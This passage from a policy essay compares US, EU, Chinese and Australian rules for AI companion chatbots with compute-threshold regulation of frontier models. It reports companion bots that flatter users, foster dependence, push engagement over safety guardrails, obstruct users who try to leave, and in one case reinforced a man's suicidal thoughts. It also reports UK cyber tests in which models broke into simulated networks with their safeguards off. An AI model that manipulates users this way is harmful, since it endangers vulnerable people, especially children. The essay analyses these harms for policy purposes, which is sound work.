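Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. If a negligent fault affected 10,000 children, the maximum would be

10,000 × $5,000 = $50 million

A child who suffers actual harm can sue as well, but emotional harm has to amount to "serious emotional distress".

SB 1119 also deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors. The deletion should take effect on 1 January 2027, with most other new California laws, but the replacement duties start six months later. Unless another law fills the gap, California's companion laws will not require apps in the first half of 2027 to remind children to take breaks. The suicide protocol requirement will still apply during that period.

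### New York's twelve restricted features

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* explains that companies must tell users they are talking to AI at the start of each interaction and at least every three hours after that, or face penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* notes that the law treats adults and minors alike, unlike parts of California's.

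Governor Kathy Hochul signed a far stricter one on 28 October 2026. The official text, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), covers any generative AI system that holds a conversation and adapts its replies, so it clearly includes ChatGPT. There are exemptions for customer service and for research or technical help, but only if the chatbot is unable to talk about anything else. For users under 18, the law restricts twelve features:

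- **Posing as a person:** suggesting that the chatbot is human, alive or has emotions, or deceiving minors about its being a machine
- **Simulating a relationship:** implying a personal or professional relationship, expressing personal opinions or emotional appeals, flattering the user, asking unprompted questions about the user's feelings, or using any similar feature that the attorney general adds by regulation
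- **Remembering:** using health or personal information from an earlier session, or from more than 12 hours ago
- **Encouraging harm:** promoting suicide, self-harm, eating disorders or drug abuse, encouraging secrecy or isolation, or producing sexually explicit content
- **Optimising engagement:** producing replies that put engagement ahead of the chatbot's safety guardrails

This list would prohibit almost all the defining features of a companion app. It covers even a fictional character if the chatbot suggests that the character is human or alive. But the clause on engagement is narrow. A company could still select the replies most likely to keep a child writing, as long as those replies didn't violate a guardrail or any of the other eleven rules.

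The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation. If a court counted each flattering reply as a violation, 40 replies could bring penalties of up to $1 million. A court can also order a company to destroy unlawfully obtained data "and any algorithm trained in such data". That could be the most serious penalty for a business like Chai's, which would lose both its reward model and the user data needed to train another.

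| Law | In force | Users protected | Main requirements | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2025 law | November 2025 | Everyone | Crisis protocol, notices every three hours | Attorney general, up to $15,000 a day |
| California SB 243 | January 2026 | Everyone, with extra duties for known minors until SB 1119 removes them | Suicide protocol, notices | Lawsuits by injured people |
| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 | 1 January 2027 | Everyone, with extra duties for minors | Crisis protocol, notices, measures against manipulation of minors | Attorney general |
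| New York S9051B | 1 January 2027 | Minors, and anyone whose age the company has not checked | No use of twelve features | Attorney general, up to $25,000 per violation |
| California SB 1119 | Mostly 1 July 2027 | Minors | Risk assessment, time limits, measures against fourteen behaviours | Prosecutors, up to $15,000 per child per violation; lawsuits by harmed children |

### Objections to the new laws

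Companies complain most about vague wording. *CalChmaber Led Coalition Letter on CA SB 1119* (2026), which CalChamber wrote for a group of trade associations, objected that an earlier draft did not make clear which duties covered adults, and called defining harm one of the hardest tasks. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, quoted by Levy (2026) in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, asks of New York's law "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, relays an example from the Forum: a chatbot that tells a child "I'm proud of you for telling me that" might be encouraging the child or breaking the rule on flattery.

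A more serious flaw is that the memory rule can stop a chatbot from using information needed to keep a child safe. In another example from the Forum, a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a chocolate bar with peanuts in it, but the rule bars the chatbot from taking the allergy into account. The same wording would seem to bar it from considering a suicide plan that a girl described the night before. California's law exempts information needed for a child's safety, and New York's attorney general may have to add a similar exception through regulations.

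Some objections to New York's law concern its effect on useful products. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, which opposed an earlier version, argued that poorer students who use AI in place of a private tutor would lose most if companies withdrew their tools. Brinsa reports that Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, fears restrictions on homework help and says the vague language raises free-speech problems under the First Amendment. The worry about tutors is partly justified, since the law covers nearly every chatbot. An AI tutor could still explain algebra without flattery or feigned emotion, but a company would find it hard to guarantee that the tutor never said "I think".

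It is still unclear whether free speech law protects a chatbot's output, because Megan Garcia and Character.AI settled their lawsuit before a higher court could decide. A rule against a company's deceptive sales techniques would probably be easier to defend than a rule against a chatbot expressing opinions.

By contrast, the child-safety groups Children Now and Encode supported SB 1119 but wanted it strengthened, and Oakland Privacy would support it only if it was amended, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final law leaves out several provisions these groups wanted. The June version of the bill would have required annual audits, allowed punitive damages and given researchers access to audit data. A later draft, in the bill history published by CalMatters (2026), would have required companies to ensure that a chatbot posed no "unreasonable risk" of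 harm to minors.

### A revenue threshold for audits

The American Innovators Network, which represents start-ups, argued that SB 1119 would cost small companies disproportionately. The final law requires independent audits every two years, with the first due by 2029, but exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue until 2032.

So the law has no compute threshold but ended up with a financial one, at the same figure that SB 53 uses for its heaviest duties. OpenAI, Google and Meta will need audits. The winning bid for Character.AI was a small fraction of that sum, so that app is almost certainly exempt, as is the small company in the example. The exemption makes sense if the aim is to reach the most users, but less if it is to check the worst products, because specialist companion apps did far worse than general assistants in the paediatric tests by Brewster and colleagues.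 Small companies still have to carry out the risk assessment and apply the time limits, but it will be years before anyone independent has to check that they did.

Connecticut's law exempts a different group: companies that supply a model to others, to the extent that the supplier does not alone decide how the model reaches users. A frontier developer that licenses its model to a companion app would normally be exempt, and the app maker would bear the duties. By contrast, the EU's duties for general-purpose models fall on the model's provider.

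### Federal action

The federal government has mostly gathered information. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, demanded details from seven companies about how their chatbots affect children and teenagers. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI face chatbot scrutiny from FTC* (2025), they included OpenAI, Meta and its Instagram unit, Alphabet, xAI, Snap and Character.AI. Only Character.AI specializes in companions. Such an inquiry can lead to a report or enforcement, but the demands do not require any company to make its chatbots safer.

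Three bills had advanced in Congress by summer 2026, according to *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026). The House had passed the KIDS Act (unrelated to the EU proposal of that name), which would require chatbots to disclose every three hours that they are not human. Senate committees had passed the CHATBOT Act and the Youth AI Privacy Act. There were also 98 chatbot bills in 34 states.

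President Trump has tried to restrain state AI laws. His executive order of December 2025 told officials to draft a federal law that would override many of them, but not child-safety protections. The order also set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, with no exception for child safety. The exception in the draft law does not cover rules that protect adults, such as the notices New York requires every three hours, so the man of 40, who already has the least protection, would be the first to lose it.

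### Australia and China

Australia regulates the content that companion chatbots may show children. Under industry codes that its eSafety Commissioner registered in September 2025, and which took effect in March 2026, companion chatbots that can produce sexual content or material encouraging suicide, self-harm or eating disorders must keep it from children, by checking ages where necessary. Industry bodies wrote the codes, but registration makes them enforceable, with penalties of up to A$49.5 million. The duties depend on the kind of service and the content it can produce, so a chatbot that kept a 15-year-old up every night with affectionate conversation would not breach them if the conversation contained none of this material.

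The commissioner has also shown that a regulator can pursue small foreign companies. In October 2025 it sent legal notices to the makers of Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI, requiring them to explain how they protected children. None of these companies is Australian or a large developer of frontier models.

China's draft rules address dependence most directly. The country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published them in December 2025 for AI services that imitate a human personality and interact with users emotionally. The rules would bar providers from designing these services to addict users or replace human contact. Providers would have to recognise signs of dependence and intervene, remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use, and have a human take over when someone threatened suicide. They also could not obstruct a user who wanted to leave,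 which would rule out many of the replies that De Freitas and colleagues recorded. Most of these protections would cover adults as well as children.

The draft does use audience size as a trigger for safety assessments. A provider would need one on reaching one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, and also when launching such a service or substantially changing it through new technology. Chai, with a reported 1.4 million daily users, would far exceed the monthly threshold, although its model may be below the EU's compute threshold. The final rules may differ, since Chinese regulators often revise drafts before adopting them.

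A Western democracy could copy the Chinese draft's user-number thresholds more easily than its duty to monitor emotions, because a company has to analyse some of its users' most private conversations to detect dependence. The draft also covers political content and national security.

### Age checks

Most US protections depend on companies knowing which users are children. Under SB 1119, a company can rely on an age signal from the phone's operating system or app store, or treat everyone as a child. If the 15-year-old girl uses her father's old phone, the company may well receive a signal that she is an adult.

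New York's rule is harder to evade. A company may accept a user's word that they are a minor, but not that they are an adult. It must offer more than one way to check age, including one that either needs no government ID or preserves anonymity, and must normally delete the data immediately afterwards. The company cannot offer the restricted features to a user until they pass the check. LaCasse notes in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that companies had only about nine weeks to prepare between the signing and the start date.

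Adults have to prove their age too. The Business Council of New York State found a contradiction in an earlier version, which defined a minor as someone the company actually knew was underage but required checks on everybody. The final text has the same structure. Civil-liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation have long opposed mandatory age checks because they threaten anonymity. That concern is stronger for companion apps, since a leak could link a person's name to months of sexual or suicidal conversation.

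A company could also avoid most of SB 1119's duties by banning minors, as long as it checked users' ages and published how it did so. Character.AI's buyer seems to be moving toward a ban, since it will not receive the accounts of users under 18. A ban protects children if the age checks work, but children who get past them will be using an app built for adults.

### Models with no operator

In principle, state laws apply to companies abroad. New York's attorney general can act against anyone "within or outside the state" who offers the restricted features to users in New York. But a court order is hard to enforce against a company with no staff or assets in the United States, and the state would have to rely on app stores and payment firms to stop doing business with it. Italy's fine against Luka was easier to pursue because Luka was known to own Replika and had a business to protect.

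Nobody at all may be responsible when a model runs on the user's own computer. An open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, compressed to half a byte for each, takes up

(8 × 10⁹) × 0.5 = 4 × 10⁹ bytes

or about 4 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. The man of 40 could download one, write his own character and talk to her offline. The state laws put their duties on whoever provides the chatbot or makes it available. A person who publishes a ready-made companion program might count, but a developer who publishes only a general model probably would not, and Connecticut's exemption for model suppliers points the same way. Even if a court held the publisher responsible, the user could remove a time limit or a suicide protocol from his own copy. A compute threshold would not help here either, because the model is far below it. For now, this loophole probably matters less than the others,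 since most people prefer an app that works at once.

### Is there evidence that companies comply?

There is little systematic evidence so far on how well these laws work, because most have not taken effect. From July 2027, California's SB 243 will require companies to report each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service, and the state will publish the data. The figures will be hard to interpret, since a low count could mean that an app has few suicidal users or that it fails to notice suicidal messages.

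Repeating the test by Brewster and colleagues would be more informative. In their study, published before SB 243 took effect, researchers posed as teenagers in crisis, and the companion apps rarely referred them to a specific resource. If the suicide protocols work, the apps should now give a referral almost every time a researcher poses as the same suicidal teenager.

In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT harmed children and deceived adults, as Levy reports. Rather than wait for the new laws, they relied on their general consumer protection laws, which apply to companion apps built on small models as well as to ChatGPT.

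## Why do many experts want to keep thresholds at the frontier?

The US companion laws apply regardless of how much compute went into a model, and most defenders of compute thresholds agree with this. They want thresholds only to identify the few models that might help someone cause mass harm, and they expect other laws to deal with the rest. Their case is strong for weapons and cyberattacks, but their approach protects users of companion apps only if those other laws exist and are enforced.

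### What a threshold is for

Heim and Koessler break the design of a rule into five decisions: which risks to counter, which models could pose them, which metric identifies those models, where to set the threshold, and what to require above it. Choosing training compute settles only the metric. A legislator concerned with emotional dependence instead of biological weapons has no reason to expect the same metric to work.

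These experts also think a crude metric should trigger only light or provisional duties, such as notifying a regulator and testing the model. The US Environmental Protection Agency similarly checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and carries out a full ecological assessment only if it does.

In the system Heim and Koessler describe, "most requirements should not hinge on the amount of training compute". Copyright and privacy duties would apply to general-purpose models of every size, and liability and criminal law would apply to everyone. They never expected the threshold to cover a suicide involving a small companion model, so such a case does not refute their argument.

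But even a filter affects which models regulators spend their limited time on. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) pointed out that no model then in use had reached the US threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Governments with very few technical staff were preparing for what future models might do, while models already in use posed considerable risks. Hooker asked governments to say openly which future risks justified this focus.

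Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker's essay lacks nuance about the function thresholds can and should have. Their criticism is fair as a point about design, but it does not address the worry about staff. Hooker's count is also out of date, since published estimates now put models such as xAI's Grok-3 above 10²⁶.

### Abilities that appear first at the frontier

Defenders also predict that the most dangerous abilities will appear first in the largest models. The best current evidence comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which built a simulated company network called Zero Energy to test whether models could break in without human help. The network has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's two Astra models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6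 Sol never did.

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the model got through AISI's test network in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168. AISI had spent five months building the network and expected it to hold out for much longer. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to get through an earlier, weakly defended network only in April, and AISI recorded just three successes in its ten attempts.

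The test conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Even so, an ability that no tested model had shown in spring was reliable and cheap by November. A regulator who was not watching the newest models would have learned of it late.

A warning that a model may reach a capability threshold can lead its developer to test safeguards more extensively. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. While Astra was still in development, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that level and had therefore scaled up the testing of its safeguards.

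The AISI results do not show that compute made the difference. OpenAI has not published the training compute of the three models, but all of them, including the one that failed, are probably well above 10²⁵ FLOP. The EU threshold would have selected all three for testing, and only testing could distinguish them, which is how Heim and Koessler want a filter to work.

A larger problem is that dangerous abilities do not stay at the frontier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that leading open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Anyone can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, so testing at the frontier gives defenders a few valuable months to prepare but does not contain these abilities for long.

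The prediction that harms will appear first in frontier models fails for emotional harm. The Chai character that reportedly reinforced a Belgian man's suicidal thoughts ran on a model that was weak even by 2023 standards. A regulator watching only frontier models would have missed it.

### The cost of testing every model

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that without a compute threshold, every new model would need expensive tests for dangerous abilities. The essay was published in 2024, shortly after California Governor Newsom questioned the use of such thresholds. It proposes a threshold between GPT-4's compute and the compute expected for GPT-5. Developers would test every model above it for the ability to copy itself or to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. If the tests found nothing dangerous, the government would raise the threshold before the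 next generation of models.

Frontier thresholds are meant to catch "anticipated" risks, which come from abilities that models do not yet have but may soon develop. Testing every model might find a few more dangerous ones, but it would require thousands of evaluations of harmless models and would be "a death knell for many startups". The essay accepts that thresholds are poorly suited to other problems, such as sexual images made without consent and racial bias. Emotional dependence is another such problem, since it is already occurring.

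AISI's figures weaken the argument about cost. A full run on its earlier test network cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus models and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model. Building a good test is expensive, but a public institute can build it once and run it on many small models without involving start-ups. Defenders of frontier thresholds could answer that a quick run may miss abilities that a determined attacker would bring out, and AISI says its set-up probably underestimated the open models slightly. Testing whether a model can help someone make biological weapons also requires rare expertise and careful handling of the results.

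Tests for companion harms need far fewer resources than tests for weapons expertise. Brewster and colleagues compared 25 chatbots using only 75 conversations and two paediatricians. A start-up that could not afford to test for weapons expertise could still afford to check what its character says to a suicidal 14-year-old, so the cost argument doesn't justify exempting small firms from companion tests.

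A fixed threshold will also exempt fewer small firms over time. Heim and Koessler cite research finding that the computing power a dollar buys doubled every 2.1 years. At that rate, a 10²⁵ FLOP training run, which they priced at about $7 million in 2024, would cost about $3.5 million by late 2026.

### Is compute a good measure of risk?

Much of the criticism of compute thresholds is about whether compute still measures ability. Hooker notes that the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which is more than 20 times its size, because better data and training methods can make up for smaller size. Nobody had publicly justified setting the threshold at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ rather than some other number, and researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale.

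*Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written by Epoch AI with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, explains how the link between training compute and ability has since weakened. Training a model to reason at length adds a great deal of ability and takes relatively little compute. OpenAI's o1 was probably based on GPT-4o, with extra training that likely took less than a tenth of the original compute. It scored 77% on a set of very hard science questions, compared with GPT-4o's 48%. Tools such as web search add ability without any training. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* adds that thresholds may become less useful as companies get more of a model's performance from the computing it does while answering.

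Incentives also make compute a less stable measure. In *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, published in Hyperdimensional, the policy writer Dean Ball contrasts compute with bank size, which US financial law uses as a trigger. Banks generally want to grow, but compute is a cost that every developer wants to cut, and a threshold gives them another reason to use less. Ball sees two bad options. If the government keeps raising the threshold, it covers only a few large companies that already test their models, and smaller companies soon match those models' abilities with less compute. If the threshold stays fixed, it will eventually cover much of the industry.

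Defenders concede much of this. Heim and Koessler list reasons for lowering a threshold as well as raising it, and the Transformer essay leaves the long-run question open. Epoch AI still expects the most advanced abilities to appear where companies spend the most compute. That is enough if the threshold is only used to choose which models to test. Ball's dilemma is harder to resolve, because abilities spread to smaller models within months.

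Hardly any of this applies to companion apps. Even if regulators replaced FLOP with a perfect measure of ability, a possessive character on an old 8-billion-parameter model would score low on it, and the user would be no better off. Counting the reward model that Chai used to keep people talking would also change nothing, because it needed only about two hours on one chip. Epoch AI's complaint that the rules ignore reward models is about ones that take a lot of compute to build and run.

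Other critics object to any measure based only on the model, and their argument does apply to companion apps. In *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, Frazier and Reddie (2025) compare a large Ford pickup, driven at 10 mph by careful adults, with small Fiats driven at 90 mph by inexperienced teenagers. They argue that the Fiats are more dangerous, so regulation should be based on how people use a machine. They would examine a model's training data and intended use, and keep compute as one possible trigger for closer review.

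That approach would immediately identify a romantic app for teenagers. But Frazier and Reddie may be wrong about the cause of the harm. They think fine-tuning mainly changes surface behaviour and that the original training data matters more. In companion apps, the later training seems to matter most, as it did in Williams and colleagues' experiment with user feedback.

*Bigger Might Not Be Better* (Van der Geest, 2025) describes great harm from a system that used very little compute. The Dutch tax authority flagged suspected benefit fraud with a simple algorithm whose inputs included dual nationality. It wrongly flagged many families, who then suffered unjust debt collection, the separation of parents and children, and in some cases suicide. Defenders of thresholds can accept all of this, because the EU regulates such systems through the AI Act's high-risk list, which includes decisions about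 public benefits regardless of compute. But the list has no entry for companionship, so this answer does not work for companion apps.

Wachter (2024), in *Limitations and Loopholes in the EU AI Act and AI Liability Directives*, proposes lowering the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and also taking the number of users into account. The threshold left out GPT-3.5, which at the time powered the free version of ChatGPT. A threshold of 10²⁴ would cover the model behind Meta's AI characters and probably Chai's newest model. But the duties would still concern systemic risk, and they would fall on the companies that trained the models, probably Alibaba in Chai's case.

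Wachter's proposal to add chatbots to the high-risk list would help companion users more, because it would put duties on the app. Wachter thinks the Commission could do this through a delegated act, but that looks doubtful for companions because the Commission's power covers only uses within the list's eight existing areas.

### Harm that nobody can undo

One argument for keeping thresholds at the frontier is that some harms can't be undone. When a companion app injures people, courts can award damages, regulators can fine the company, and legislators can write a better rule to protect future users. Such responses may come too late to be useful after an engineered pandemic, so rules to prevent one have to be in place beforehand.

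Liability also loses its force when the harm is enormous. Wachter cites European compensation of between €20,000 and €1.5 million for a death. At the top rate, a catastrophe that killed a million people would create claims of

1,000,000 × €1,500,000 = €1.5 trillion

which is more than almost any company could pay. A company that can lose only what it owns has too little reason to prevent a loss many times larger.

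Some correction is under way for companion apps. In *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, Mills (2026) lists the Character.AI settlements, Italy's fine against Replika's maker and a 67-page complaint to the US Federal Trade Commission, which all came within 14 months.

Later correction doesn't help the people already harmed, though, and a suicide is irreversible for a family just as a pandemic is for a country. Correction was also slow. The Belgian man's death became public in March 2023, but New York's first companion law did not take effect until November 2025. Courts in the EU may do less than defenders of frontier thresholds hope. Wachter reports only 209 to 452 product liability cases a year across the bloc, and considers the burden of proof almost insurmountable for people without expert help, although the new Product Liability Directive eases it in some cases. Small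 companies can also run out of money, as Character.AI did while families' claims against it awaited final settlement.

The best reply from defenders of frontier thresholds is that society can survive being slow to correct companion harms, but might not survive being slow to correct the worst catastrophes. That is a good reason to act early against catastrophe, but it does little to justify waiting on companion harms, since evidence about them is already coming in and many of the remedies are cheap.

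### A hypothetical comparison of expected harm

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, define risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. Multiplying the two gives the expected harm, which lets us roughly compare a frequent moderate harm with a rare mass harm. The numbers in the example below are invented.

Suppose that 20 million people use companion apps, that 1% of them become seriously dependent each year because of the app, and that each case costs the person 0.05 years of healthy life, or about 18 days. The expected harm is

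20,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 10,000 healthy years lost per year

Suppose also that frontier models create a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a catastrophe that kills a million people, each of whom loses 40 years:

0.0001 × 1,000,000 × 40 = 4,000 healthy years lost per year

On these figures the companion apps do more harm. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

| Assumption changed | Companion harm | Catastrophe | Larger |
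|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 4,000 | Companion |
| Yearly chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 40,000 | Catastrophe |
| Catastrophe kills 100,000 people | 10,000 | 400 | Companion |
| The app causes only a fifth of the dependence | 2,000 | 4,000 | Catastrophe |
| Each case costs about two days of healthy life | 1,000 | 4,000 | Catastrophe |
| 200 million users, counting general assistants | 100,000 | 4,000 | Companion |

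Which harm ranks higher depends on the chance of catastrophe, and the two are equal at 1 in 4,000 a year. Nobody can estimate that chance well enough to say whether it is above or below that figure. Koessler and colleagues call estimates of AI risk highly unreliable, so they want them to inform decisions but not determine them. The harm from companion apps is uncertain because researchers have not yet measured how much dependence the apps cause, although they could.

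Expected harm also doesn't account for people giving some harms more weight than others. Someone who thinks human extinction would be far worse than the deaths of everyone alive at the time would give catastrophe much more weight, and someone particularly concerned about children would do the same for harm from companion apps. US oil and gas facilities, for instance, must meet stricter risk limits near schools and hospitals.

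Limits on each person's risk can hide a large total. Koessler and colleagues cite British nuclear rules, under which a yearly risk of death below one in a million for a member of the public is "broadly acceptable". A chatbot that raised its users' suicide rate by 1%, from about 9 in 100,000, would add

0.01 × 0.00009 = 0.0000009

or 0.9 in a million, just inside that limit. Yet across ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in 2025, it would mean 720 more deaths a year.

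A legislator also needs to know how much each rule would reduce the harm. If frontier testing cut the starting risk of catastrophe by a tenth, it would save 400 healthy years of life annually, while a rule that cut companion dependence by a tenth would save 1,000. This ranking matters only if one rule would replace the other, since a country that can afford both has no reason to choose.

### Do frontier rules crowd out consumer protection?

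Frazier and Reddie warn that a focus on compute "risks diverting attention and resources" from better signs of harm, and van der Geest fears that regulators will overlook the simpler systems already in use, but neither source shows that these things have happened.

There is little sign in US state legislatures that frontier laws use up the political will for companion laws. California passed SB 53, its frontier law, and SB 243, its first companion law, in the same 2025 session. New York has also passed both kinds of law. Illinois has a frontier law but was not among the twelve states that had passed companion laws by September 2026. So two of these three states with frontier laws also protect companion users, compared with ten of the other 47. Three states are too few to prove anything, and a legislature that is keen to regulate technology will tend to pass both kinds of law. Still, if frontier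 laws did use up that political will, California and New York would be unlikely to have passed two companion laws each.

The EU's record gives the critics more support. The Commission's powers over frontier models took effect in August 2026, but the amendments described in EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties, which apply to particular uses of AI. The Commission had made reviewing the compute threshold a priority for the year, and in May it decided only to monitor companion chatbots.

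Other explanations fit these facts at least as well. The high-risk duties would not have covered most companion apps anyway, and the Commission said it was waiting to see how the existing bans worked. EU consumer law is also slow for its own reasons. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) responds to a review of how consumer law worked between 2017 and 2023, so the proposal came about three years after the period reviewed. The Commission's work on frontier models did not prevent it from proposing both that law and the KIDS Act by the end of 2026, the latter of which Roeingh describes as a shift from regulating what AI tells children to regulating how companies design it to interact with them.

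Crowding out is more plausible in enforcement, because the same officials may have to do both jobs. The AI Office supervises frontier models and also chatbots whose makers trained the underlying model, such as ChatGPT and Meta's AI characters. A serious cyber incident could easily pull its few technical experts away from a slow investigation into teenage dependence. National authorities supervise small apps built on downloaded models, so the main danger there is that those authorities have too few staff. The Commission could help settle the question by publishing how many AI Office staff work on each kind of harm.

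## What could trigger duties instead of compute?

A rule based on what a chatbot does can cover both companion apps and general assistants, whatever models they run on. Rules based on the size of the model, the audience or the company tend to leave out one or the other. No proposed trigger works well for a character that someone runs on a home computer, because no company takes part in the conversation.

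Three examples show where the triggers differ:

- a companion app with a million daily users, whose model took 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, half the EU threshold
- a general assistant with hundreds of millions of users, some of whom use it for companionship, on a model well above the threshold
- a home model with 8 billion parameters, which a man has downloaded already fine-tuned to play a girlfriend and runs offline

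### A lower compute threshold

Lowering the threshold to 10²⁴ FLOP would cover the companion app's model, but also many models that have nothing to do with companionship. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models each threshold will cover by projecting how much computing power the industry will use for AI and dividing it among models of different sizes, in roughly the proportions of 2017 to 2023. Its median forecast is 77 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2026 and 165 by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306 for 2028. For 10²⁶ FLOP, the medians are 24 and 81.

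Lowering the compute threshold tenfold brings in several times as many models. At the end of 2023, the database behind the forecast contained four models above 10²⁵ FLOP, 19 above 10²⁴ and 54 above 10²³. The threshold would have to be about 10²² FLOP to cover GPT-J, which Chai was using when the Belgian man died. Nobody has a reliable count of models at that level, because the database includes only notable ones, such as those with a thousand citations or a million monthly users.

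The price of a training run gives a better idea of who would be covered. Scaled down from Heim and Koessler's estimate of $7 million for 10²⁵ FLOP, the computing for GPT-J would cost

$7,000,000 × (1.5 × 10²² / 10²⁵) = $10,500

A university group or a small start-up can afford as much compute as it took to train GPT-J. A compute threshold low enough to cover GPT-J would therefore also put duties on people who train small models for translation or coding.

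Even a threshold of 10²² FLOP might miss the app's maker, depending on how the law counts compute. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) recommends counting all the compute a developer uses on a model but leaving out open models it obtained for free, since their history is often impossible to trace. The companion company would then count only its own fine-tuning. In the earlier example of 10,000 romantic conversations, that was 4.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, less than 1/20,000 of the threshold. Casper and colleagues leave open whether to treat a model differently if the original was already above the threshold. Counting the original's compute would cover the companion company, but also every small firm that fine-tuned such a model, whatever its product.

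Wachter supports a lower threshold, but Kumar and Manning suggest that as more models cross the threshold, governments either lighten the duties on less risky models and hire more staff, or exclude some models. They also tested a threshold that moves with the largest training run. About 14 to 16 new models a year would fall within a factor of ten of the largest, which a regulator could manage. But that threshold would rise every year, leaving companion apps further below it.

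### The number of users

Audience size is a better guide than compute to how many people a chatbot could harm. Whether a user threshold would cover the companion app depends on where it is set. The app would easily pass the 100,000 monthly users in China's draft rules, but would probably fall far short of the 45 million monthly EU users at which the Digital Services Act's heaviest duties begin.

Which users the law counts also matters. *Who profits when AI earns your trust?* (Goutbeek, 2026) notes that OpenAI reported 120.4 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search feature, and that the European Commission was considering whether to designate the feature as a very large search engine. Designation would cover search but not the conversations in which people become attached to ChatGPT.

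A user threshold places no burden on a start-up until it grows, but by then its users may already be attached to its product, which makes changes harder. Goutbeek describes how OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, then restored it within days after protests from users who had formed emotional bonds with it. Replika's maker also reversed its removal of erotic role-play after users reacted as if they had lost a partner. Some duties, such as having a protocol for suicidal users, should therefore apply from the first user.

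A company could avoid the threshold by splitting its audience among several apps, unless the law combined their user counts. The home model has no registered users, and counting downloads would be a poor substitute because a downloaded model may never be used or may be copied thousands of times.

### Company revenue

The main advocates of a revenue threshold are Appenzeller and Perault (2025), in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*. They write for a16z, a venture capital firm that has a financial interest in exempting start-ups because it invests in AI companies and was an early investor in Character.AI.

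Their criticism of thresholds based on training cost is still sound. When several companies contribute to one model, it is unclear whose costs count. They estimate that the final training run for one DeepSeek model, built on Meta's Llama, cost less than $1,000, while all the research behind it at both companies cost closer to $1 billion. Revenue is easier to measure, and a company with high revenue can pay for lawyers and audits.

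Appenzeller and Perault also describe revenue as a measure of how people use AI. This is less convincing, because a homework tutor and a simulated girlfriend can bring in the same revenue.

They consider a Colorado proposal of $5 million too low and a Texas proposal of $100 billion high enough to spare start-ups. A $5 million threshold would cover the companion app if it earned more than $5 a year per daily user. At $500 million, the figure in California's laws, it would have to earn $500 per daily user, which is unlikely. A $100 billion threshold might miss even ChatGPT. If its roughly 100 million paying users each spent $20 a month, they would bring in

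100,000,000 × $20 × 12 = $24 billion a year

and OpenAI would need more than three times as much from other sources to reach the threshold.

Revenue also lags behind user growth. Goutbeek notes that start-ups often use investors' money to attract users at a loss before they try to make a profit. A free companion app could therefore have millions of attached users and hardly any revenue, and the home model brings in no revenue from the man who runs it.

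### What the chatbot does

Small differences in wording determine which products the US companion laws cover. Fraser and colleagues compare the exemptions in New York's 2025 law and California's SB 243. New York exempts systems "primarily designed and marketed for" efficiency, research or technical help, so OpenAI could argue that the law doesn't cover ChatGPT. California exempts systems "used only for" such purposes, which plainly doesn't describe ChatGPT.

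Goutbeek would go further and base duties on how people use a chatbot, because many people who come to rely on one began by using it for work or study. A company could not then avoid the duties by advertising its companion as a productivity tool. To avoid them, it would have to discourage health-related conversations.

A rule based on use needs its own threshold, and whether that is a share or a number of users affects which apps it covers. A rule that applied when 1% of users were attached would miss ChatGPT, where OpenAI put the share at 0.15%. A rule that applied at 100,000 attached users would cover ChatGPT, but would exempt an app with a million users unless at least a tenth of them were attached. The law could apply if a company met either threshold, but the company would have to analyse private conversations to find out, and would have a reason to keep its count low. California's test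 of whether a system is *capable* of meeting social needs requires no such monitoring, but it covers many chatbots that hardly anyone uses for company.

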